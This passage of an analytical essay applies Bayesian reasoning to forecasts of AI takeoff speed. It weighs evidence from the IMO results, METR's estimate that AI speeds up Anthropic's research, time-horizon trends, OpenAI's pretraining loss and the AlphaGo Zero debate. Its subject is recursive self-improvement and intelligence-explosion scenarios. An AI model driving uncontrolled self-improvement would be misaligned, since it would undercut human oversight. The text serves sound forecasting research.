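Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* describes a result of the kind he had in mind. In 2024 the company used AlphaProof, which works in formal mathematics, and AlphaGeometry 2, which solves geometry problems. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI both used language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. The programmer Willison (2025) notes that neither used Lean, the proof-checking language. OpenAI's researchers said they had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. Google trained its model further on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints for Olympiad problems.

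The result looks more like steady improvement in general models than a jump by a specialised one. Two companies reached the same score in the same week by somewhat different methods, as one would expect in a crowded field. A mathematician quoted by Mowshowitz thought that solving problems that take about an hour and a half was right on the trend METR had measured. Christiano's reason for moving towards a hard takeoff therefore has less support than it would have had if a specialised prover had won alone.

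Some evidence points the other way. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team at OpenAI began its attempt only a few months before the contest. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the team had used an idea few people believed in and that the result surprised many of his colleagues. This is closer to engineering effort producing a sudden gain. Specialized provers were also good enough by then to match the result. Epoch AI notes that Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs as AlphaProof did, solved the same five problems.

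It is also uncertain how general the methods were. A critic discussing OpenAI's announcement pointed out that a computer can in principle check any mathematical proof, so training might have taken advantage of such checks even if the company designed nothing specially for mathematics. Success at the Olympiad couldn't show whether the same technique would work on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

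The result probably matters more for the question about 2040 because it came from general models. A system that reasons well in ordinary language is closer to doing research in many fields than one that only proves theorems is. The gold medal can therefore justify most of Christiano's promised update on timelines, but much less of his update on takeoff speed.

His original figures allow this. Suppose that in 2022 he had divided his 8% into 6% for a gold by a special prover and 2% for a gold by a general language model. If the first would have raised his credence in a hard takeoff to 55% and the second to 35%, the average after a gold would still have been 50%. Someone more alarmed by general methods might choose 45% after a special prover's gold and 65% after a general model's, which also averages 50%. Both versions obey the theorem, so we can't use it to choose between them now that we know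 how the gold was won. If he had written down one of these versions in 2022, we would know which to use.

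## Choosing observations that separate fast from slow takeoff

Christiano decided before the Olympiad how much he would update, but he had picked a question with little bearing on takeoff speed. People can estimate in advance how much they will learn from different observations, and use that to decide which are worth following.

### Expected information

The calculation needs a measure of uncertainty. For a credence p it is

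H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at a credence of 50%, 0.72 bits at 20% and zero at certainty. The expected information in an observation is a person's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty they expect to have afterwards, averaged over the outcomes. Conservation of expected evidence says that the credence itself has no expected change. Uncertainty does have one, and it is always downwards unless the observation is irrelevant.

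Suppose someone has a 20% credence in a fast takeoff and considers two questions. The first is whether AI will solve a famous open problem this year. The second is whether AI systems that do research will double the pace of algorithmic progress without extra computing power.

| | Famous problem solved | Algorithmic progress doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if takeoff will be fast | 95% | 60% |
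| Probability if takeoff will be slow | 90% | 20% |
| Probability overall | 91% | 28% |
| Credence in a fast takeoff if it happens | 20.9% | 42.9% |
| Credence in a fast takeoff if it doesn't | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Expected information | 0.004 bits | 0.084 bits |

For the doubling, the expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.28 × 0.985 + 0.72 × 0.503, or 0.638 bits, a reduction of 0.084 from the 0.722 the person started with. That reduction is about twenty times what they would expect from the famous problem. A missed doubling and an unsolved problem would be equally strong evidence, since each has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. But the person gives the famous problem only a 9% chance of going unsolved, so they will probably see it solved, which would barely change their estimate.

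By the same measure, Christiano could expect his Olympiad bet to provide about 0.011 bits of information about whether there would be a hard takeoff. He would have needed seven or eight such bets to expect as much information as from the doubling.

A dramatic event can have low expected information. Suppose someone thinks that if takeoff will be fast, there is a 2% chance that a company will announce this year that an AI designed a far better successor in a week, and that if takeoff will be slow, the chance is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the announcement would raise a 20% credence in fast takeoff to 83%. But the expected information is only 0.006 bits, because the announcement almost certainly won't happen. The likelihood ratio is the right measure once something has happened, but expected information is better for choosing what to watch. Timing also matters. Christiano's comparison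 of four-year and one-year doublings of world output would be very informative, but much of the information would arrive too late to use.

People still have to think of good questions. In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a structured way of finding them. It asked experts on AI risk to start from a distant outcome and name an earlier event that would greatly change their forecast of it. The experts then supposed that the event had or hadn't happened, and looked for the next informative event along that branch. By the forecasters' own estimates, the resulting questions were more informative than ones taken from existing forecasting sites. Nobody can yet check those estimates against the distant outcome.

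A tree for takeoff speed might begin with whether the pace of algorithmic progress doubles. If it does, the person's probability of a fast takeoff is 42.9%, and they might next ask whether the pace will double again within a year, still without extra computing power. Suppose they give this a 50% chance under a fast takeoff and 15% under a slow one. A second doubling would take them to 71% and its absence to 31%, so the answer would provide about 0.10 bits of information on average. If the first doubling never came, the same question would provide almost no information, because its answer would be obvious. They would learn more by asking why progress hadn't sped up.

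### What a software feedback loop would look like

Good questions can also come from the mechanism that is supposed to make takeoff fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that can do all AI research and development. Such systems could run I. J. Good's loop of self-improvement through software alone, using the chips they already had instead of waiting years for new chip factories. However, researchers find the easy improvements first, which could slow the loop.

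The outcome depends on which of these effects is stronger. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If effort so far is I, efficiency S grows as

S = Iʳ

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each month is proportional to S, and so to Iʳ. The proportional growth rate of I is then proportional to Iʳ⁻¹, so it rises over time if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before, which is 0.71 times as long when r is 2 and 1.19 times when r is 0.8.

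Speed also depends on where the process starts. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take in this simple model:

| r | First doubling takes one month | First doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 25 months | 12 years |

Nobody knows how many doublings it would take to go from human-level to vastly superhuman AI. If ten were enough, the takeoff could be fast with r at 1 or slow with r at 2, depending on the pace of progress at the moment of full automation. A measurement of r above 1 should still raise a person's credence in a fast takeoff, and one below 1 should lower it, but that initial pace matters about as much.

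Forethought estimated r by comparing the speed of past software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. For large language models, it cited an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The cost of running a model of given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on an estimate that efficiency doubled every six months for both training and running models. It concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put r above 1.

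The width of that interval matters because r depends on the doubling time. If research effort doubled once a year (an invented figure), a six-month doubling time would make r equal to 2, while the ends of the confidence interval for training, five and fourteen months, would make it 2.4 and 0.86. Rates of improvement vary even more in other fields. According to Forethought, an analysis of algorithms in general found that close to half the classes it covered had hardly improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

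### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against this kind of loop in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He points out that good ideas get harder to find. His main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Economists have calculated that sustaining it takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

That is good evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't put r below 1. Chip density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, while an 18-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, so by this measure r was close to 5. Chips weren't doing the research, so Moore's law didn't lead to runaway growth. An argument from diminishing returns has to show that they are steep enough to outweigh the extra effort that better software supplies, and returns in this example didn't diminish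 nearly that steeply.

Thorstad also doubts that gains in efficiency turn into equal gains in intelligence. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant number of rating points, so exponential growth in computing power gives only steady growth in playing strength. The implications for takeoff are unclear because there is no agreed scale of intelligence. The feedback loop depends on how much research a somewhat better model can do. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges from recent experience that a moderate rise in measured capability brought a large rise in useful research labour. If future models score higher on benchmarks without contributing much more to research, Thorstad's doubt will look justified and a fast takeoff less likely.

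His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need computing power. A common simple assumption is that labour and computing power matter equally, with effective effort proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling labour alone then multiplies effort by only about 1.4. A person who put r at 2 before considering this should expect each doubling of automated labour to produce one doubling of efficiency, which is the threshold where progress neither speeds up nor slows down. Forethought also uses researcher numbers to stand for effort, but AI companies' stock of chips was growing in the same years, so some of the progress credited to people was probably due to bigger experiments.

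Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips can do more research as software improves. It makes a similar reply to the objection that training a new model takes months. Both replies are plausible, but they leave open how much of the bottleneck would remain. Comparing a laboratory that gave its AI researchers far more labour with one that gave them far more chips could help settle the matter. A fast takeoff would become more likely if the extra labour kept producing results, and less likely if automated researchers mostly waited for experiments to finish.

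The gap between developers could also help distinguish fast from slow takeoff. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, each starting with a doubling time of one month. If r is 1, the leader stays three doublings ahead, an eightfold advantage. If r is 1.2, its advantage grows from about elevenfold when the follower starts to about seventyfold by the time the leader has completed ten doublings. A lead that widens without a matching difference in chips is therefore evidence for a fast takeoff, and a steady or shrinking lead is evidence against one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because secrets leak, companies copy each other's methods, and several developers could go through a fast takeoff almost together.

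### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure part of this loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's best scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

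Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

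This comes close to the invented question about doubled algorithmic progress, though the answer depends on the wording. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which falls short of a doubling. But overall progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI assistance did not speed up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that algorithmic progress must therefore have sped up by more than the headline figure. To double the overall rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of earlier progress, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two thirds.

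Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, then estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Allowing for some uncertainty, she took algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Her final estimate was roughly tenfold. Anthropic employees have informally reported about twelvefold, which is close to her estimate but only a weak check on it. In July, METR (2026) listed self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold and twofold from two other sources and noted that both urged great caution in interpreting them.

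Davidson made a strong update towards shorter timelines, because AI was already much better at AI research than he had thought. He made only a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion. A doubling of speed without serious delays from limited computing power ruled out the strictest bottleneck views, but a bottleneck might still appear later, which he had always found more plausible. He also expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates after that.

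This last point means that the invented figures overstated how informative a doubling would be. If AI will speed up research two- or threefold even on the way to a slow takeoff, a doubling must be more likely in that case than the 20% assumed. Raising that probability to 40% lowers the credence in a fast takeoff after a doubling from 43% to 27%, and the expected information from 0.084 bits to 0.019. A more diagnostic question is whether the pace keeps climbing as AI takes over more of the work, with computing power growing no faster than before. A fast takeoff becomes more likely if it does, and much less likely if progress stays at about twice its old rate even when AI does nearly all the research.

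In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor updates on METR's findings because he had already expected something like them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the improving.) He contrasts himself with Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even if the two agreed entirely about what the result means for takeoff, they could update by very different amounts.

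The acceleration also has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Those models learn to work through problems step by step by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. No coding assistant was good enough to have caused that doubling. Anthropic's doubling came a year later, so it may be the same one-time gain from the same technique. Epoch AI also finds that the best ECI score across the industry began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

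Davidson replies that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it some other way, and that if the same effort produced more progress, that supports a higher r. But one very productive technique doesn't show that later ones will be as productive. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant from here, as OpenAI's did after its jump. A second acceleration at Anthropic, without a comparable new technique, would favour METR's account. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers together doesn't help much to decide between them, since it fits both a laggard catching up and a leader starting to pull away.

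### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurement of AI progress, METR's time horizon, is much more informative about timelines than about takeoff speed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs, and it doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour job.

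In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

That is very fast progress, but some people had forecast it. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, according to Planned Obsolescence, a new model had already reached about 12 hours. By November the result was close to her original median, though METR had changed the tasks by then. Someone who shared her January forecast should have updated substantially in March and then partly reversed that update.

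We would also expect a steady exponential before either kind of takeoff. If the loop is operating, though, the doubling time itself should shrink as AI takes over research. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so a fall to 3.6 months could be an early sign. Part of the fall comes from the choice of tasks, however. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 for largely the same models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

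The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On METR's revised scale, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Much of that rapid progress was within the range where longer tasks were barely harder. The same effect can't explain progress above half an hour, which has been at least as fast.

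Mistakes in timing the human experts seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for them changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though it could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The data didn't allow a test of whether METR used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

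The larger dispute is about what the tasks represent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap was growing.

Someone who thinks AI research consists mainly of coding and measurable optimisation will read the time horizons as a forecast of when it will be automated, while someone who thinks the hard part is choosing what to work on will read them as a forecast about software engineering. Under either reading, they give little evidence about how fast AI would improve after that research is automated. Getting evidence about takeoff from this measurement would require a fixed set of tasks that included messy research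 problems. A shrinking doubling time on those problems would favour a fast takeoff. If horizons on checkable tasks kept growing while messy research improved slowly, that would favour a slow one.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. On 22 November OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

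This would be strong evidence for a feedback loop if AI had caused it, since researchers usually expect improvements in loss to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI might bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But the record starts to fall steeply in early 2026, and gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research to one model, and then train larger models on chips it already had. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

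The long flat stretch before 2026 fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

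Models became far more capable during those flat years because companies were improving the later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that, in general, loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole accelerated sevenfold.

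Broader indices of capability showed no matching break in trend in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing out a longer answer. A model that predicts single words better might not make equally good use of a long chain of them. METR has checked this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

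The next year of data should help to separate these explanations. On gw's account, the fall in loss should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips. If AI is now driving pretraining research, the fall should continue at the new rate or get steeper. Suppose a person gives a 70% chance to the steep fall lasting through 2027 if there is a strong feedback loop, and 30% if there isn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for the loop, but the ratio for a fast takeoff is smaller. If they give a strong loop a 60% chance under a fast takeoff and 30% under a slow one, the steep fall has a probability of

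0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

under a fast takeoff and 42% under a slow one, a ratio of only 1.3. The observation loses much of its force at the second step, because a slow takeoff can also include a strong loop for a while. It can still shorten timelines considerably, since better pretraining makes every later stage of training more productive.

### Tests of judgement

A feedback loop that runs without people needs AI that can choose what to work on as well as carry out experiments. The ability to choose may lag behind other abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in picking a new research direction.

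METR's November update included tests of this kind of judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' evaluation designs still improved over the year, from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it for the newest models.

Progress at Anthropic could double even if AI models have weak judgement. Research can speed up a great deal because engineering now takes much less effort, even if people still have to choose the questions and judge the results. Two kinds of task are also a small sample, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check.

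Someone who had expected judgement to keep pace with coding should now expect fully automated research to arrive later. The implications for takeoff speed depend on whether models' judgement improves gradually or suddenly. If it improves gradually, human researchers will gradually have less to do, and the speed-up will be spread over the whole period. If it stays poor for years and then a new technique closes the gap within months, the automated engineers will already be in place, and progress could accelerate abruptly. The past year's improvement looks gradual, but a single step is not enough to establish a trend.

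Repeating the evaluation-design test to the same standard would therefore be more informative than any single result. Steady gains between rounds would favour a slow takeoff, and a sudden jump would favour a fast one. If METR's staff came to find the models' designs as useful as their own but the pace of AI research hardly changed, that would be strong evidence against a fast takeoff, because the loop would then include evaluation design, the part it had seemed to lack.

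## Weighing an advance once it has happened

Most advances happen before anyone has written down how they would interpret them. People then have to estimate how likely the advance was under each hypothesis after learning that it happened, and they may persuade themselves that they half expected it. Four questions help, in this order. How probable was the advance if takeoff will be fast, and how probable if it will be slow? How did the news reach you? How much evidence does it add beyond the last piece of news you counted? Does it bear on takeoff speed, or on something else, such as timelines?

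### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from the games of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. It passed the best human players after three days and became the strongest version yet. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of AlphaGo's two.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky called AlphaGo Zero "an element of evidence" for his side of his long argument with Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to improve as many companies slowly accumulated knowledge and built specialised parts, so that no single system could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought architecture, the basic design of a mind, mattered much more.

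Yudkowsky gave three reasons. First, AlphaGo Zero played better without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Second, one laboratory had got well ahead of everyone else with a simple design. Third, Go programs had gone in two years from nowhere near beating a professional to playing far better than any professional, without an AI improving itself. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

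Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers have long had simple general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most software solves problems by combining many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected broad AI to do the same. He treated the news as raising the number of known simple tools from N to N + 1.

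One commenter complained that Hanson was only looking for ways the evidence might not apply. AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of tools rather than joining one, and played better as a result.

Other commenters asked what would change people's minds. Someone who leaned towards Hanson's view named a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a trend, but it was only one data point. Someone who appears to be Hanson replied that this was a reasonable account of the most relevant evidence. An undecided commenter would have moved towards a fast takeoff on learning, for example, that human thinking takes up 90% of the time in important research.

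One commenter would have taken it as evidence against a fast takeoff if researchers had worked hard on networks that redesign themselves and seen no large gains. The commenter already expected any intelligence explosion to be much smaller than Yudkowsky feared.

### How much the program was worth

The argument from human knowledge deserves the most weight. Suppose a program like AlphaGo Zero had a 60% chance of appearing by 2017 if architecture matters more than accumulated knowledge, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The second figure can't be very low, because Hanson's view always allowed narrow tools to do well without much knowledge. The likelihood ratio is 2, or one bit, but it applies to the dispute about architecture. To get from there to takeoff speed, suppose architecture has a 70% chance of mattering more if takeoff will be fast and 40% if it will be slow. The probability of the program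 was then

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51%

with a fast takeoff coming and 42% with a slow one, a ratio of about 1.2. It would raise a 20% credence in a fast takeoff to 23%. If DeepMind had tried and failed to do without human games, the credence should have dropped to 17%.

DeepMind's lead is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky suggested that others could not copy the program because Google had special chips or DeepMind had rare expertise. Either advantage could give a company a lead in a narrow field whether or not he was right about AI as a whole, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1.

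The argument from speed is awkward, because Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo either and said that reality had turned out more extreme than he was. An event that surprises both sides can still favour the side it surprised less. If Yudkowsky had given such rapid progress a 10% chance and Hanson 5%, the likelihood ratio would be 2, the same as for 80% and 40%. But Hanson pointed out that AI had often progressed quickly in narrow domains, so it isn't clear that his figure would have been lower than Yudkowsky's.

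Multiplying these three ratios together would count some of the evidence more than once, because all three arguments describe the same program. A system that needs no human games is likely to be simpler, and to improve faster, than one that does. A combined likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1.5 in favour of a fast takeoff seems fair, which would raise a 20% probability to between 23% and 27%. That is a larger update than Hanson allowed, but it is closer to his answer than to proving Yudkowsky right.

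Yudkowsky also made a proposal that would have helped later. He wrote that if Hanson's defenders now say that the real world, unlike Go, is full of facts that an AI can't learn quickly, they should write that assumption down and look out for evidence against it.

In 2023 a reviewer reread the whole debate for predictions that could by then be checked, and asked whose readers would have been more surprised by the results. Yudkowsky had correctly dismissed Cyc, a hand-built database of facts about the world, which Hanson thought promising. Hanson had correctly expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread from one system to another. He also did better on computing power, since Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's.

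The reviewer found evidence for both men on the value of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did without it, but DeepMind's later StarCraft program started from human games, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. Overall, the reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead. Several readers scored the same predictions differently, and one remarked that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may have been too vague to test in the first place.

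Language models are much better evidence about broad AI than a Go program is. Someone who raised their probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 23% in 2017, because architecture seemed to matter more than knowledge, should have reversed most of that increase when the most general systems turned out to depend on human writing.

### How the news arrived

AI companies announce their successes and seldom their failures. It might seem to follow from conservation of expected evidence that their announcements are worthless, since they would never announce the opposite. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of rational agents, explained in 2019 why this is wrong. What a person should update on is having learned of an advance. Write obs(E) for learning that E happened. Then

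P(H) = P(obs(E)) × P(H | obs(E)) + P(not-obs(E)) × P(H | not-obs(E))

Someone who doesn't hear of an advance may hear nothing at all, rather than a report of failure. Demski's example is a check he sometimes makes to see whether he is dreaming. When he is awake, he can look around, think carefully and conclude that he is awake. In a dream, he hardly ever thinks to try. The check therefore almost never gives the answer "asleep", but the answer "awake" is still reliable because he completes the check only when he is awake.

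Suppose a company will make an announcement if its AI systems double the pace of its research this year, and will otherwise say nothing. If the chance of a doubling is 30% when a fast takeoff is coming and 10% when a slow one is, an announcement raises a 20% credence in a fast takeoff to 43%. A year of silence lowers that 20% to 16%, even though nobody has reported a failure.

Selection weakens an announcement as evidence when the company had many chances to make one. Suppose AI solves either 5% or 3% of the open mathematics problems people give it. If the company names one problem in advance and AI solves it, the likelihood ratio is 5/3 in favor of the higher rate. If the company instead tries a hundred problems and announces whatever works, it will have at least one success 99.4% of the time if the rate is 5%, and 95.2% of the time if it is 3%. The likelihood ratio for hearing that AI has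 solved an open problem is then only 1.04.

The remedy is to find out how many problems the company tried. Five successes in a hundred would favour the higher rate by about 1.8 to 1, while three would favour the lower one by about 1.6 to 1. OpenAI gave such a figure when it released hundreds of mathematical papers on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%, and that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions. They note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Rates like these mean little unless the problems are similarly difficult. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had on the others.

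Being asked a question can be evidence about what has happened. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and called anything over 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake, as it recognised afterwards, was to ignore the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed. If people are a hundred times as likely to ask when there is a proof as when there isn't, being asked should have raised Claude's estimate from 0.05% to nearly 5%.

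### People who argue for one side

An essay that argues for a fast takeoff will present evidence for one whether or not one is coming. Demski used to ignore such arguments and look only at why the writer held the view. He gave this up because it would mean ignoring a mathematical proof whose author had searched only for a proof and never for a refutation. For instance, Anthropic had every reason to want Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to be right, but that doesn't affect whether the proof-checkers accept it.

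His rule for weaker evidence is to estimate how convincing a case you would expect from this person, given that they choose what to include, and then update on how the actual case compares. A more convincing case than you expected should raise your confidence in its conclusion, and a less convincing one should lower it, even if every fact in it supports the conclusion.

Suppose a reader with a 20% credence in a fast takeoff is about to read such an essay:

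| Strength of the essay's case | Probability if takeoff will be fast | Probability if takeoff will be slow | Credence in a fast takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| Middling | 35% | 40% | 18% |
| Weak | 15% | 30% | 11% |

A middling case for a fast takeoff makes this reader slightly less confident of one. The same method applies to a sceptic's essay about a plateau. But as a commenter pointed out to Demski, how persuasive an argument sounds may have little to do with how good the evidence is. If so, the three ratios should all be close to 1, and the reader would do better to look for evidence that nobody has selected.

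In late November 2026, even a mediocre advocate could easily find material to argue for a fast takeoff. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof, the proofs separating two classes in complexity theory, a possible framework for quantum gravity and many solved combinatorial problems, some from a 16-year-old using AI on a laptop. It acknowledges that people still set the agenda, but concludes that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". A reader who already knew what had happened that month should have expected an article like this whether takeoff was going to be fast or slow.

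### Counting one advance many times

Suppose AI scores rise on ten benchmarks, and each rise has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a fast takeoff. If the rises are independent, the ratios multiply to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and a 20% credence becomes 94%. If they all reflect one new model, the ratio for the whole set is still 1.5 to 1, and the credence becomes 27%.

To avoid the mistake, ask how probable each new item was given the ones you have already counted. For two items A and B,

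P(A and B | fast) / P(A and B | slow) = [P(A | fast) / P(A | slow)] × [P(B | A, fast) / P(B | A, slow)]

The last factor is close to 1 if A had already made B likely under both hypotheses.

Suppose a much better model has a 60% chance of coming out this year if takeoff will be fast and a 40% chance if it will be slow. With such a model, each benchmark has a 95% chance of rising sharply, and without one it has a 10% chance. The first rise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.39 in favor of fast takeoff. A second brings the combined ratio to 1.49, because a better model is now nearly certain to exist. However impressive they look, rises on the other eight benchmarks can't take it past 1.5, which is 60% divided by 40%.

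*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) builds a case of this kind from events over six days in November. It lists the Riemann proof, two proofs of a single conjecture that Anthropic and OpenAI posted five hours apart, a proposal about quantum gravity that a physicist developed with GPT-6 Astra, a historian's use of the same model to identify the likely artist of an 1808 sketchbook, and an essay by Meta's chief AI officer warning that superintelligence is arriving. Bauschard urges care about several of these claims. But even if they all hold up, they are not fully independent evidence, because two come from one model, two prove the same theorem, and the essay is one person's opinion of evidence that the reader may already have counted.

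Two results can be independent evidence on one question but not on another. In the AlphaGo Zero discussion, one commenter called the program a third or fourth data point, because neural networks had already done well at recognising images and playing Atari games. Success in each new field is a further test of how widely neural networks apply, but all of these successes involve the same tool, so together they add only one to the count of simple general tools that AI researchers have found.

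### Dramatic events

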